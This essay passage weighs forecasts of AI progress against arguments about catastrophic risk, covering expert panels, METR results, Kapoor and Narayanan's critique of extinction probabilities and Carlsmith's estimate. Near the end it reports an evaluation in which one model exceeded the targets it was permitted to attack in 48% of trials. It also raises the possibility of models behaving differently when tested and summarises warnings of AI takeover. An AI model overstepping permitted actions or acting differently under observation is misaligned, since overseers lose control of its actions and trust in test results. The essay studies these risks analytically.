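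The Forecasting Research Institute's own panel expects a much slower transformation. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) recruited 339 experts on computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, and questions them roughly every month. For results published in June 2026, it asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

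If METR's horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow from 27 hours to 2,000, a working year, in a little over six doublings, or by about September 2028. That is some twenty years before the panel's dates, but the milestones differ. A single profession that is hard to automate would be enough to delay the panel's milestone, while METR's tasks are mostly software with checkable answers. The panel also answered in April and May, before the autumn's results. In 2022 the superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts did, but by 2026 their median date was three years earlier than the experts'.

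### Kapoor and Narayanan on extinction probabilities

The forecasts above concern the speed of AI progress. In their July 2024 essay "AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy", the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that nobody has a comparable basis for estimating the chance of extinction.

Kapoor and Narayanan considered three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as insurers do, but humanity has no past extinctions to count. The second is to calculate from known laws, as astronomers do for asteroid strikes, but nobody has such laws for AI. The third is personal judgement, which people can trust when the forecaster has a record on similar questions. Kapoor and Narayanan said no such record exists for extinction, and that skill at predicting elections doesn't show skill at predicting very rare events.

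It is easy to see why such a record would be hard to build. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, and none of them happens. Even if 1% was exactly right, that would occur

0.99^100 ≈ 37%

of the time. It would take about 300 such questions without a disaster before anyone could be fairly confident that 1% was too high, and there is only one human species to ask about.

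Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a number from someone's intuition is not such a reason. They preferred policies that make sense across a wide range of risks. In a 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology", they developed this into a case for resilience, which means preparing society to withstand many kinds of accident and misuse. They also predicted that AI would spread through the economy over decades.

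Some forecasters reply that published numbers at least show people where they disagree. A minister who reads that experts say 3% and superforecasters say 0.38% can ask each group what the other has missed. Scott Alexander had already defended probabilities for one-off events in March 2024. He argued that a number is a convenient way to say how likely you think something is, and that giving one isn't a claim about how much you know. Saying "unlikely" takes the same judgement as saying "5%", but the listener has to guess how unlikely you mean.

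Both replies are right about conversation, but a law needs a stronger basis than a clearly stated opinion. The tournament's results support Kapoor and Narayanan, because worried and calm forecasters were about equally accurate on short-term questions. But their objection, like Pinker's complaint about such numbers, can't justify ignoring the danger. It applies mostly to expensive measures. Independent testing and incident reporting make sense whether the risk is 3% or 0.38%, while a long global pause is much harder to justify at the lower figure.

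Kapoor's latest comments were about capabilities. When METR released its results in November 2026, he welcomed the more open-ended tests, said he was not surprised that models fell short on them, and called for much more work.

### How far fast progress supports the fear

The speed of progress counts against people who called these capabilities fantasy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of problems written to be difficult for professional mathematicians. Critics who said in 2022 that language models would soon stop improving were wrong, and the people they dismissed as science-fiction fans were closer to the truth.

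It does less for the prediction of catastrophe. Of the six steps behind Joe Carlsmith's estimate of about 5%, rapid progress bears mainly on the first two, that people can build AI that plans strategically and have strong reasons to. If both were now certain, his total would become

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 10%.

So even if every forecast of AI's abilities proved correct, that would only double it, unless faster progress also made the later steps more likely by leaving less time for safety work.

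Researchers can now test some of those later steps on real systems. OpenAI gave models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the targets they had permission to attack. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. Sol's result supports the premise that training can produce behaviour developers don't want. Astra's suggests that developers can also train it out, at least when they know to test for it. Neither result shows what a model would do if it could tell a test from real use.

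A further premise is that AI will improve itself so quickly that people lose their chance to correct mistakes. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thought METR's findings at Anthropic were strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. AI had sped up research there without a shortage of computing power for experiments, which ruled out the view of the most pessimistic economists about this bottleneck, but a shortage could still come later.

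Paul Christiano has gone further than most. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he warned in November 2026 of a potential AI takeover within six to twelve months and called for a pause. Even with such a short deadline, a year without a takeover would be only weak evidence against the forecast. If one person had put the chance of a takeover that year at 10% and another at 0.1%, the odds favouring the second forecast over the first would rise by only about a tenth.
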